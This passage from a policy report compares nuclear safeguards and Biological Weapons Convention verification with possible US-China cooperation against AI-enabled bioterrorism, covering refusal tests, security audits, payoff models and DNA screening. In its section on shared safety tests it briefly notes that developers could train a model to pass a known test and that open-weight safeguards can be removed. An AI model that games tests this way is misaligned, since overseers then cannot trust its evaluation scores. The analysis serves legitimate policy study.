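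The IAEA also publishes the measurement error it expects from each type of plant, based on operating experience from the 1970s. It is 0.2 percent for an enrichment plant and 1 percent for a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. For 500 kilograms of plutonium, 1 percent is 5 kilograms. This is one standard deviation, so if no plutonium has been diverted, about two-thirds of results fall within 5 kilograms of zero.

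Suppose the manager of such a plant wants no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, he has to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 8.2 kilograms. If a thief then takes 8 kilograms, enough for a bomb, the results will scatter around 8 kilograms instead of zero, and the alarm will go off only about 48 percent of the time. A lower threshold would catch more thefts but also cause more false alarms.

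| Alarm set at | Chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing | Chance of noticing a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 kg | 5% | 48% |
| 5 kg | 16% | 73% |
| 2 kg | 34% | 88% |

Accounting works much better for small stocks. At a plant that handles 50 kilograms with the same 1 percent error, the alarm could be set at 0.8 kilograms, and the loss of 8 kilograms would be obvious. Large plants can get some of this advantage by balancing their books more often, since each balance then covers less material. But an employee can still steal a little at a time, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion.

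The result may also come too late. The IAEA estimates that someone with every facility ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, so an annual balance could reveal the loss months after the bomb was built. The nuclear system has therefore never relied on counting alone. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last measurement, cameras record who came near it, and guards can stop a thief. The IAEA advises drawing the boundaries of accounting areas where seals and cameras can back up the measurements.

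The strictest form of this checking does not apply between the great powers. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States, Russia and China, the IAEA's conclusions covered only material in "selected facilities". American teams in Russia relied on site visits, contracts and the cooperation of Russian staff. If cooperation between rivals requires checkable progress, the nuclear case met that condition modestly.

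### Why a copied file leaves no gap

A material balance cannot detect the theft of model weights, because a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place. In the plutonium example, the alarm sounded 5 percent of the time without a theft and 48 percent of the time with one, which is poor but informative. An inventory of weights would give the same result whether or not someone had copied them. Better measurement would not help, because a computer already measures the file perfectly.

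An AI company can still watch for copied model weights leaving its systems. Someone who copies the weights has to send them over a network or carry them out on a drive, and the largest models' files are big enough that a company might notice if it limited and monitored outgoing data. This monitoring resembles the cameras and guards that protect nuclear material. A foreign government could not easily confirm that it works, though, because it would need to see inside the company's network.

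A rival inspecting a country's defences against AI model theft would also be one of the most likely thieves. Russian officials had reason to worry that American visitors would learn military secrets, but nobody thought the visitors had come to steal plutonium, because the United States already had tonnes of it. Washington and Beijing do have reasons to want each other's best models, and letting one inspect the other's defences could help it steal them.

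### Biology resisted verification before AI

Living organisms cause much the same difficulty as files, because they multiply. Ten doublings turn one unit of a culture into about a thousand, so a laboratory could lose a sample and soon have as much as before. An inventory therefore cannot establish that nothing has gone missing. A small lawful stock can also be grown into a large one.

Biology has no equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) depends heavily on purpose. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues) explains that the treaty's first article covers agents of any origin, in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". An inspector who found a flask would therefore have to judge why it was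 there. According to a paper from a 1994 conference of the treaty's members (United Nations, 1994), experts who had studied possible verification measures still had open questions about the identity, types and quantities of agents.

Inspectors would also struggle to tell a weapons facility from a civilian one. At a congressional hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2001), the opening speaker asked how far anyone could verify the treaty when the same microbe and equipment could make a vaccine one day and a weapon the next. A fermenter has hundreds of civilian uses, while enriching uranium to 90 percent has few.

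Governments tried anyway to strengthen the treaty, which had no verification measures. Its members had met since 1995 to negotiate a legally binding addition, called a protocol, according to Whitehair and Brugger, reporting for the Arms Control Association. On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States would support neither the draft nor further talks on the same lines. By then the talks had run for 23 sessions over some six and a half years, according to International Information Programs' *Statement by the United States to the Ad Hoc Group* (2001).

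The Bush administration was already making its case two weeks earlier, when Edward Lacey, a senior State Department official for verification, told a House subcommittee that the treaty was "inherently difficult to verify" and that national intelligence was essential to detect cheating, according to International Information Programs' *Testimony of Dr. Edward J. Lacey* (2001). The Arms Control Association explained that American officials consider a treaty verifiable if they can detect a violation with high confidence before it becomes a militarily significant threat. Mahley had told Congress that the United States never expected the protocol to meet that standard and had instead sought greater transparency.

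Most of the other negotiators wanted to go ahead. According to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, more than 50 of about 55 participating states had spoken in favour of using the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision. Some American specialists reply that the talks would have stalled anyway, because a few states were holding out for terms that would have weakened the treaty. Governments have since had no verification system for biological weapons to build on.

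The failed protocol was supposed to reveal whether governments were secretly making weapons, which is harder than checking laboratory security. People who doubt cooperation on AI, such as Michael O'Hanlon, often cite its failure. Washington has good reason to demand very strong evidence that a state is not making weapons, because a state that cheats gains one. China would gain no such advantage from careless security at its laboratories, just as Russia gained none from a rusting fence. Evidence that could not expose a hidden weapons programme might be enough to show that a government is training its inspectors and checking who works with dangerous microbes.

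In practice the two kinds of visit are hard to separate. American intelligence agencies suspect several states of keeping offensive biological programmes, so Chinese officials would probably suspect American visitors of looking for weapons, whatever the visitors claimed to be examining. They might refuse access, as Rosatom did at its warhead plants.

### The Geneva talks in 2026

The treaty's members returned to the subject in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. The group held its ninth session in Geneva on 17–21 August 2026. According to Richard Guthrie's daily accounts, collected in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text of their final report.

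That figure makes agreement look closer than it is. The group works by consensus, and no government has to stand by a paragraph it has accepted unless the group adopts the whole report. On the opening day, delegations reopened paragraphs they had accepted in informal meetings. Some of the most contested issues remain unresolved. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out transfer controls, where some members want easier access to biological materials and technology, and others insist on their right to refuse exports.

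Delegates were discussing another working group on verification, not inspections themselves, and whether any arrangement the group considered could be legally binding. The United States raised questions about the phrase "legally binding", and India wanted any arrangement to treat all members equally. By the last day, delegates had settled most of the list of topics the new group might examine. If the talks succeeded, the treaty's members would have an agreed agenda, which they have lacked since 2001, but no means of checking one another.

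The United States and China, the two countries that matter most here, also had a smaller dispute over the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that researchers at Chinese and American universities helped to write. American diplomats proposed deleting the draft report's sentence about the guidelines. China said earlier drafts had used the word "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". The two governments argued over this even though the code includes no inspections or penalties.

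The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The group is due to report to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, expected agreement in December but warned that without it "the whole process risks imploding".

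In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the treaty's members to stop analysing the details of the proposal and use the opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* is more sceptical. It reports finding no official text of the prepared remarks and suggests that other parts of the government may not have agreed to some of the speech's policy comments. AI might help analysts sort through trade data or satellite images, but it would not remove the basic difficulty, since a model, like an inspector, can only infer what a fermenter is for.

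Governments publish some information even without verification. Members of the treaty are supposed to submit annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures. CBW Events (2025) counted 117 for 2025, a record for the sixth year running. Nobody systematically checks the declarations, and they are useful mainly because a government that declares nothing stands out.

Guthrie points out that biological weapons did not spread as many commentators feared, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. If he is right, a shared norm helped limit their spread without any means of checking compliance, which supports Zheng Lefeng's hope for agreed red lines. The Soviet Union, however, signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for most of two decades.

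### What could be measured for AI

How closely the two countries need to check each other depends on the kind of cooperation they attempt. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, distinguishes contingent cooperation, in which a state acts only if its rival does too, from demonstrated cooperation, in which each acts for its own reasons and shows the other what it has done. Contingent cooperation needs strong verification because either side could gain by cheating at the other's expense. The newsletter argues that under demonstrated cooperation, each side has to report only enough for the other to see that it has taken meaningful action.

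A better lock on a Russian nuclear store protected Americans even if nobody improved the locks in Tennessee, but restricting one country's AI models does little good while the other's equally capable models remain open to everyone. Each government may be willing to act for its own reasons, but it can't tell whether its action is achieving much without knowing what the other has done. Checking therefore matters more for AI models than it did for security at nuclear sites, although it need not be as strict as in arms control.

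Shared safety tests are the most promising way to check progress. Both countries could agree on a set of requests that a model ought to refuse and compare how often their models refuse them. If they also adopted the common guidelines that Chan proposes, the tests would show whether developers had followed them. Neither country would need access to the other's model weights or buildings. When a developer releases a model's weights, it loses custody of the model, but a rival can then test the model without permission, which makes it far easier to examine than any Russian warhead plant was.

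The arithmetic is similar to that for the plutonium plant. Suppose testers send a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of refusing all 300, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this holds only for requests like those in the test. Real attackers can study how the model works and choose their own requests, a problem that doesn't arise when weighing plutonium.

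Testing a model has other weaknesses that weighing uranium does not. A good set of dangerous questions, with its answers, must itself be kept from terrorists, so the two governments might share scores and harmless substitute questions instead. Developers could train a model to pass a known test, which is a reason to keep part of it secret. A score also applies only to the version tested. A company may replace its model within months, and users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards the day after the test, whereas uranium removed from Kazakhstan stays out of the country.

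Security audits of AI developers come closest to what the American teams did at Russian sites. An auditor could check who has access to unreleased weights, whether the company monitors outgoing data, and how it responds to a staged break-in. The full findings would show thieves where security is weak, so neither government would share them with the other. They might exchange a summary from an auditor whom both trusted. ChinaTalk suggests neutral intermediaries, some of them Swiss, for work on DNA synthesis screening, where a government could report what share of the market its companies screen. Auditors of AI companies would need to be similarly neutral, and finding one that both Washington and Beijing would let inside a leading laboratory could take years.

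The simplest thing to check is whether a country has adopted published rules. Anyone can read a regulation, count the companies that have filed under it and see whether they publish test results. Qi Haotian suggests starting this way, with each side adopting baseline practices in parallel and regulators holding limited technical exchanges. Reading a rule reveals very little about whether anyone enforces it, but having the rule gives officials a person to question and makes a lapse embarrassing.

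| Measure | How a rival could check it | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Kilograms removed | Weigh the material on arrival | How much remains elsewhere |
| Buildings upgraded | Visit, if allowed | Whether staff keep using the equipment |
| Reactors converted | Inspect the new fuel | Little, for that reactor |
| Shared safety tests | Run the same tests | How the model responds to other requests, and what users of open weights do to it |
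| Security audits | Rely on an agreed auditor | Whether thieves have already made a copy |
| Published rules | Read them | Whether anyone enforces them |

### Comparing American and Chinese safeguards

Some comparisons already exist. According to ChinaTalk, leading Chinese models score about as well as Western ones on tests of biological knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, but have much less effective safeguards. The newsletter makes this claim in one sentence without figures, so it should be tested with a proper comparison.

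In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with openly malicious requests much more often than the American models it tested. The tests covered harmful requests in general rather than biology in particular, and developers in both countries have since replaced those models.

Who runs the test also matters. Chinese officials could easily dismiss such a finding because the Commerce Department also administers the export controls on chips for China and wants foreign customers to buy American AI. American officials would be as suspicious of a Chinese report that criticised an American model. A test that both sides designed and each ran on the other's models would be harder to dismiss. Researchers in the two countries might agree on one fairly quickly, judging by the Shanghai laboratory's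 call for stronger testing.

If the gap is real, it may reflect how Chinese developers release their models rather than less concern about terrorism. They publish more of their best models, and a developer has less reason to work on safeguards in a file that anyone can modify than on safeguards running on its own servers. This also limits what a comparison can show, because testing the chatbot on a company's website measures the company's filters and monitoring as well as the model, whereas testing a downloaded copy measures only the model. A Chinese model could score well on its developer's website and badly as a download, and both results would be accurate.

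### Effort and outcome

The IAEA defines "verification effort" as the level of its activities, such as how often inspectors visit and how intensively they measure, and keeps this separate from the conclusions it draws. A hundred inspections would not by themselves settle whether anyone has diverted plutonium. Even the agency's most favourable conclusion, that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, rests on having found no sign to the contrary.

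Effort is easier to check than results, and some of the best-known figures on nuclear security measure effort. The Energy Department's total of "secured" Russian buildings, for example, included some that were still waiting for upgrades. Even where the work was complete, nobody could show how much a new door had reduced the chance of theft.

No terrorist has set off a nuclear explosive in the 35 years since the Soviet collapse, but that doesn't show that security work reduced the risk. If the chance had been 8 percent every year, 35 years without an attack would still happen about one time in twenty. The record rules out a very high annual risk, but it is consistent both with security work having cut the risk from 4 percent to 1 percent and with the risk having always been negligible.

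Removal and conversion did meet the higher standard, at least locally. After the uranium left Kazakhstan, nobody could steal it there, and confirming this didn't require a survey of terrorists. The only measurement was the material's weight, but the inference was safe because fissile material is a necessary input, so less material in fewer places means fewer opportunities.

With AI, that last step is missing, because AI is only a contributing input. Even if a model refuses every request in a shared test, an attacker may have other help. Both governments could report excellent scores while the danger grew because somebody in a third country had published a better biological design tool.

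Chan proposes that the two countries share information about people who have tried to misuse AI models, including their patterns of behaviour and likely aims. This would be more direct evidence of the danger than a count of rules, but it would be ambiguous, because a rise in detected attempts could mean that more people are trying or that companies are getting better at noticing them. Governments may also be reluctant to report, since no country likes to advertise how many potential bioterrorists it has, as ChinaTalk observes about suspicious DNA orders.

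Experiments like the 2025 laboratory trial of novices come closer to measuring risk, because they test how much AI helps. That trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which made it less sensitive than the balance at the imaginary plutonium plant. With success rates as low as those in 2025, a standard trial would need roughly 430 people in each group, instead of about 75, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 percent to 10. A larger trial would be expensive and would have to use harmless tasks, and new models might make it out of date before anyone published the results. But American and Chinese researchers could run trials of the same design in their own laboratories and compare the results, without either government opening a site it wanted to keep closed.

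## What cooperation costs each side in the competition

A government may refuse to take precautions that would put it behind a rival, even if it can check the rival's precautions. This was rarely a problem with nuclear material security, but an AI model that could help a terrorist is also useful to companies, scientists and armed forces, so limiting it can weaken a country's competitive position.

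### Locks that left the deterrent alone

A nuclear deterrent is the ability to retaliate with more damage than any attacker would accept. It depends on how many warheads would survive a first strike and whether the missiles and crews would work. A country can put a new fence around a research reactor or move an institute's spare uranium into one building without changing either.

Each country also had its own reasons to do the work. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* credits both independent and cooperative efforts for better security in the United States, Russia and China. *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, by Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress, reports that American work with China continued while the two governments clashed over trade, the South China Sea and North Korea. One would expect this if the work weakened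 neither side's position in those disputes.

Cooperating on nuclear security put neither side at much of a disadvantage, but NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has now derailed official American and Chinese engagement on it.

### What the United States shared and what it withheld

Cooperation required little sacrifice in the competition, with an important exception. A lock on the weapon itself, unlike a lock on the storeroom, involves the deterrent directly. Around 1960, the United States developed such a lock, the permissive action link, which prevents anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. Americans are safer if a rival's weapons have these locks too, because they make the weapons harder for a thief or a rogue officer to use. Yet the United States shared this kind of technology with some countries and withheld it from others.

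In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding tries to explain the difference. He uses declassified documents and interviews to trace how American officials made these decisions in four cases.

| Country | Period | Technology | Trust between scientists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Early 1960s | Simple early locks | Little | Shared |
| China | 1990s | Complex | Too little | Withheld |
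| Pakistan | Around 2000 | Complex | Too little | Withheld |
| Russia | From the mid-1990s | Complex | Built up between laboratories | Shared |

The early locks were simple enough that Americans could explain the basic design without giving away sensitive weapons information, according to the summary of Ding's Soviet case in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Engineers built later versions deep into the warhead's electronics, so a drawing was no longer enough. The recipient's engineers needed long conversations with the people who had made the lock work, during which either side could reveal how its own warheads were designed. Ding finds that governments will take this risk only when their scientists know each other well enough to judge what they can safely discuss. Scientists at American and Russian laboratories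 had developed that kind of relationship by the mid-1990s.

The comparison between the Soviet Union and China best supports his argument. The United States helped the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War and refused China in the 1990s, the opposite of what we would expect if hostility had decided these cases. But the cases also differed in other ways. Pakistan is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the Nonproliferation Treaty, which gave American lawyers a separate reason to object. American relations with China were poor after the 1989 Tiananmen killings and worse after the espionage accusations of 1999. Four cases are too few to separate these influences from the effect of complexity.

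Later work with China fits the point about trust. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, describe a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and included security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. They write that it built on long relationships between American and Chinese scientists. Their account is modest support, because Brandt and Hecker were both involved in the programme and its subjects were less sensitive than warhead locks.

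Ding's distinction is useful for AI because safety measures also differ in how much contact between engineers they require. Two governments can agree on a list of requests that models should refuse by exchanging a document, much as the Americans could explain an early lock. Helping a rival build the classifier that enforces the list is more like explaining a later lock, because the engineers would have to discuss how their company's model behaves and which dangerous requests its filter still misses.

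Securing model weights probably falls in between. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common standards for it while each developer keeps its defences secret. Countries have done this with cryptography, agreeing on international standards while keeping their own secure implementations.

### One model for commerce, science and defence

Most safety measures cost money, but a rival gains nothing from that. A measure has a competitive cost when it gives the rival an advantage. If an American company makes its model refuse many biology questions, vaccine researchers lose some help, which is an ordinary cost. If those researchers then switch to a Chinese model, the cost becomes competitive because the Chinese developer gains customers and income and learns what scientists want.

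The same general-purpose model may write software for a bank, analyse data for a laboratory and help a defence ministry with planning. A government that delays its best model for safety reasons therefore delays all these uses.

The US government seems very aware of this cost. Interfax-Ukraine reported that Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful handling, but that the United States would not allow anything that could control or restrain it.

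Of the possible restrictions, those on publishing models would hurt China most. A Chinese company with too few advanced chips to serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres can still reach them by publishing its model for them to run on their own computers. Publication also reassures customers who would rather not send data to a Chinese company. A ban on publishing the strongest models would take away this way of reaching customers, while most of the leading American companies would lose little because they sell access to closed models.

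### Chips, copied models and laboratory tools

American chip controls make American safety proposals look more suspicious in Beijing. Bucknall and colleagues describe the controls as explicitly designed to protect an American advantage in AI. When the same government proposes limits on AI models for biosecurity, Chinese officials have to ask whether those limits have the same purpose.

The chip controls have probably slowed China down without stopping it. Brundage and Werner argue that they are only delaying when China gets very powerful AI, and that they have pushed Chinese researchers to use chips more efficiently. If so, the United States will eventually need China to take precautions against terrorism whatever happens to the chip trade, and the controls are making it harder to ask for those precautions.

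The two policies came into conflict in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington tightened its curbs days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. Evidently two governments can fight over chips and promise AI cooperation in the same week, though such a promise requires almost nothing of either side.

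The other dispute is over copying through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into industry. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation can transfer selected skills, though not all of a leading model's abilities, to a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

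American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of it might be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended the technique as standard and made no concrete commitments. In September, several US agencies publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and evidence that Washington wanted a monopoly over computing power. Beijing had already made a similar charge against US companies, as Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reported in July.

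An American company that checks its customers' identities and watches for unusual patterns of questions will catch some would-be terrorists and also some people collecting answers for a Chinese developer. The company has good reason to catch both. But a Chinese official who hears that Washington wants stricter checks on users, in the name of biosecurity, can't easily tell which purpose came first.

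In biology, China worries about depending on foreign tools. Wang and van der Kley's *PRC Fears Dependence on US-led Core Biotech Tools* finds that this dependence varies across the stages of a synthetic biology project. At the design stage, scientists everywhere rely on databases run mainly from Europe, the United States and Japan, and the leading AI design tools are Western. Chinese tools such as ByteDance's Protenix build on methods that American researchers invented.

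At the building stage, Chinese companies dominate the routine global supply of made-to-order DNA, but the chemistry and the best enzymes for joining pieces together still come from abroad. Chinese companies compete well in short-read sequencing, which reads DNA in small fragments, but Western companies control the long-read machines needed to piece together a whole genome accurately. Self-reliance is an explicit aim of China's five-year plan for the bioeconomy, and Wang and van der Kley think Chinese companies are gradually developing their own tools.

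Foreigners control most design tools and biological databases, so a biosecurity measure that limits who may use them would restrict China's access. Chinese scientists might have to prove their good intentions to an American university before using its model, and a future American government could use the same checks to shut them out. China's own databases are less open than the international ones, so neither side has a strong claim to be defending open science.

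### A payoff example

A simple calculation can separate measures that a country would take anyway from measures that need a bargain. Suppose that two rivals are each considering the same precaution. It brings its adopter a benefit *d*, because the adopter's own people are safer. It brings the rival a benefit *s*, because an attack that begins in one country can harm the other. It costs the adopter *c*. A country that adopts it alone also loses *r* to the rival, for example when customers move to the rival's less restricted models. Each country's payoff is then:

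- *d* + *s* − *c* if both adopt it
- *d* − *c* − *r* if only this country adopts it
- *s* + *r* if only the rival adopts it
- 0 if neither does

If the rival adopts the precaution, a country does better by adopting it too when *d* + *s* − *c* > *s* + *r*. If the rival doesn't, the country does better by adopting it when *d* − *c* − *r* > 0. Both conditions reduce to *d* > *c* + *r*. The benefit to the rival, *s*, drops out because a country receives the benefit of its rival's precautions whatever it does.

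In this example with invented numbers, two precautions have the same benefits but different costs. The low-cost precaution has (*d*, *s*, *c*, *r*) = (5, 4, 1, 1), and the high-cost one has (5, 4, 3, 4).

| This country | Rival | Payoff, cheap precaution | Payoff, expensive precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts | Adopts | 8 | 6 |
| Adopts | Does not | 3 | −2 |
| Does not | Adopts | 5 | 8 |
| Does not | Does not | 0 | 0 |

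With the cheap precaution, 5 is more than 1 + 1, so each country does better by adopting it whatever the rival does. It gets 8 instead of 5 if the rival adopts and 3 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. With the expensive precaution, 5 is less than 3 + 4, so each country does better by refusing, and both end up with 0. Both would prefer a joint deal, which would give them 6 each because *d* + *s* is 9 and *c* is 3. But each could then get 8 by secretly breaking the deal while the other kept it.

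The less burdensome precaution suits demonstrated cooperation because each country would take it anyway, while the more burdensome one requires contingent cooperation. ChinaTalk quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy. He expects the most important AI safety measures to be domestic for now, and thinks an agreement of the form "We do X because you've promised to do it too" is unlikely. ChinaTalk expresses hope that repeated demonstrated cooperation will build enough trust for harder bargains. In the example, trust doesn't change the burden of either precaution, but it can make each side more confident that the other will keep its word.

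Better locks on fissile material fit the cheap column well because *r* was close to zero for Russia and the United States paid most of *c*.

The example assumes that a precaution protects its adopter equally well whether or not the rival takes it. That is doubtful for AI models, since an attacker can switch to the rival's. Suppose instead that a cheap precaution is worth 5 to its adopter and 4 to the rival when both adopt it, but only 1 to each when one adopts it alone. A sole adopter gets 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the rival gets 1 + 1 = 2. Joint adoption is still worth 8 to each. Each country then wants to adopt if the other does and refuse if the other refuses. Neither gains by cheating, so they need reassurance more than enforcement, and comparing published rules and test results might be enough.

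The two sides have a better chance of cooperating on the expensive precaution than the table suggests if they face the choice every year. Suppose the deal has a 90 percent chance each year of surviving unrelated events, such as a trade war or a spy scandal, and that a side ends the deal if it catches the other cheating. Cheating gains 2 this year (8 instead of 6) but risks future payoffs worth 54 on average, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below about 4 percent. If the deal has only a 50 percent chance of surviving each year, the future payoffs are worth 6, and the chance of being caught must be at least a third to deter cheating.

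Political instability and weak checking therefore make each other worse. This is discouraging because unrelated disputes ended nuclear cooperation in 1999 and 2014. The threat to end the deal also won't deter cheating if a year of it can give one side a permanent lead. People who expect the AI race to have a decisive winner will be much more pessimistic about the expensive column than people who expect the lead to keep changing hands.

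The same precaution may also burden one country more than the other. If the burden is light for Washington and heavy for Beijing, Washington should adopt the precaution anyway, but Beijing has no reason to follow. Washington could change that only by offering something in return, as it did when it paid for fences at Russian nuclear sites.

### Four measures, from cheap to expensive

Incident warnings would probably put each side at less of a competitive disadvantage than the other measures under discussion. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings. A government that warns its rival of a stolen model or a dangerous failure admits a weakness, but its companies keep their products and customers. The government also benefits if the rival responds sensibly instead of suspecting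 an attack.

Deciding what to report is difficult. Bucknall and colleagues recommend agreeing on a common definition of an "AI incident", how serious an incident must be before it is reported, and who should learn what about it. Public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep private. A warning system also works least well when an incident would embarrass the government that has to report it, and in ChinaTalk's view, China tends to hide its biosecurity failures.

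Sharing information on suspects would hardly affect the AI race either, but it would expose intelligence. A name sent to Beijing could reveal how an American company monitors its users or where an agency has an informant. The suspect might also work for the other government, as some of the people in Anthropic's misuse cases appear to have done. As the payoff example suggests, most of the benefit of passing on a name goes to the country that receives it, so the sender has little reason to share names unless it gets some back.

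Governments can still act on their own suspects without any exchange with each other. ChinaTalk proposes starting there, with each country dealing privately with the customers its companies flag. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the United States and China have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, which is a precedent for going further.

How much a side gives away by sharing its test methods depends on the test. A rival could make little use of a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. A test of a model's most dangerous abilities reveals more, because testers have to draw out the model's best performance, and the techniques for this can improve any model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which researchers found raised scores on many tasks and which some developers now build into their products.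 A good measure of a dangerous ability could also guide someone trying to create that ability, and tests of biological ability may involve secrets that have nothing to do with AI.

Limits on open release would do the most competitive harm. Chinese developers would lose their main way of reaching foreign users, and a developer elsewhere that kept publishing would gain those users. Leading American companies mostly sell closed models, so Beijing could reasonably suspect that Washington was asking China to give up its better product. But allowing the release of a dangerous model would be a permanent mistake, since nobody can recall a published model.

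A narrower rule might be acceptable. The two governments could require developers to test models for biological risk before publishing their weights, and to withhold only those that crossed an agreed threshold. If few models crossed it, *c* and *r* would both be small, and a country worried about terrorists might adopt the rule in its own interest.

| Measure | Cost in the competition | Likely form |
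|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Low | Demonstrated |
| Acting on one's own suspects | Low | Demonstrated |
| Exchanging names of suspects | Low for AI, high for intelligence | Contingent |
| Exchanging refusal tests | Low | Demonstrated |
| Exchanging tests of dangerous abilities | High | Contingent, if at all |
| Testing before open release | Moderate | Either, depending on the threshold |
| Broad limits on open release | High, especially for China | Contingent |

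Screening DNA orders belongs near the cheap end, because its cost falls mainly on companies that make DNA and hardly touches AI developers.

### Do safety talks hand a rival an advantage?

People who distrust safety talks with China have reasonable grounds. Bucknall and colleagues, who favour some cooperation, list four risks. Joint research may advance AI in general, because better safety often makes a model more useful. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly for safety, and it also improved chatbots' performance. Cooperation may also help the weaker side catch up, expose secrets about other technologies, or let a partner sabotage shared work. If the two countries jointly built a tool for checking compliance, one might hide a flaw in it that let its own systems pass.

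The history of civil nuclear trade, a related field, offers a warning about cooperating with rivals. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that China's nuclear industry owes much of its success to systematically acquiring foreign technology, including through lawful trade. It adds that Beijing uses the industry to draw other countries into debt and dependence, and has put expansion ahead of safety. On this view, what the United States considered cooperation helped a rival gain influence over other countries.

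That history is about selling reactors, which are themselves valuable technology. It is a good argument against sharing classifiers or methods for testing dangerous abilities, but a weak one against sharing incident warnings, which would give a Chinese developer almost nothing it could sell. The sceptics also have a point about bargaining. In the Straits Times report, an economist describes Xi's warmth towards Trump as a way to stop further chip controls, so American officials may fear that safety talks will become a reason to relax the controls. They could refuse to relax controls in exchange for cooperation on safety, but they would then have little to offer when a measure places a heavy burden on China.

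Defenders of the talks reply that much of what the two sides would share is already common knowledge. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017. They judge that agreeing on good practice is relatively safe, because the two sides would mostly be writing down what they already know. They also judge research on verification to be safer than joint testing or shared computing. Even standards carry some risk, since governments have used them to favour their own companies.

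Brundage and Werner concede that safety and capability are deeply intertwined, and point out that nuclear technology posed the same difficulty. They also think American leadership on safety could make American products more attractive abroad, in which case some precautions would bring in customers. That may be true for banks and hospitals, but it is less likely for a biologist whose legitimate questions a model keeps refusing.

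The two camps disagree most about how much the rival's safety is worth. If Chinese models have weaker safeguards, as ChinaTalk reports, Americans would benefit more from Chinese improvements than the Chinese would from American ones, so the United States, as the leader, has a selfish reason to help. The Kennedy administration reasoned this way when it explained its nuclear weapon locks to the Soviet Union. But the locks were simple devices that would not help the Soviets build a better missile. American AI companies have few safeguards that are both as useful to a rival and as harmless to share.

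## DNA synthesis screening as the closest counterpart to material security

Screening DNA orders comes closer than most AI safeguards to being both useful to a rival and harmless to share. Companies that make DNA run the checks, often with free software, so a government can require screening without slowing its AI developers. Of the measures against AI-enabled bioterrorism, screening is probably the most comparable to physically securing uranium.

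Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts that in 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a piece of DNA from one of history's deadliest viruses for delivery to a London flat. Three years later, five large manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members check orders and customers under a shared protocol. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government.

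### From order to shipment

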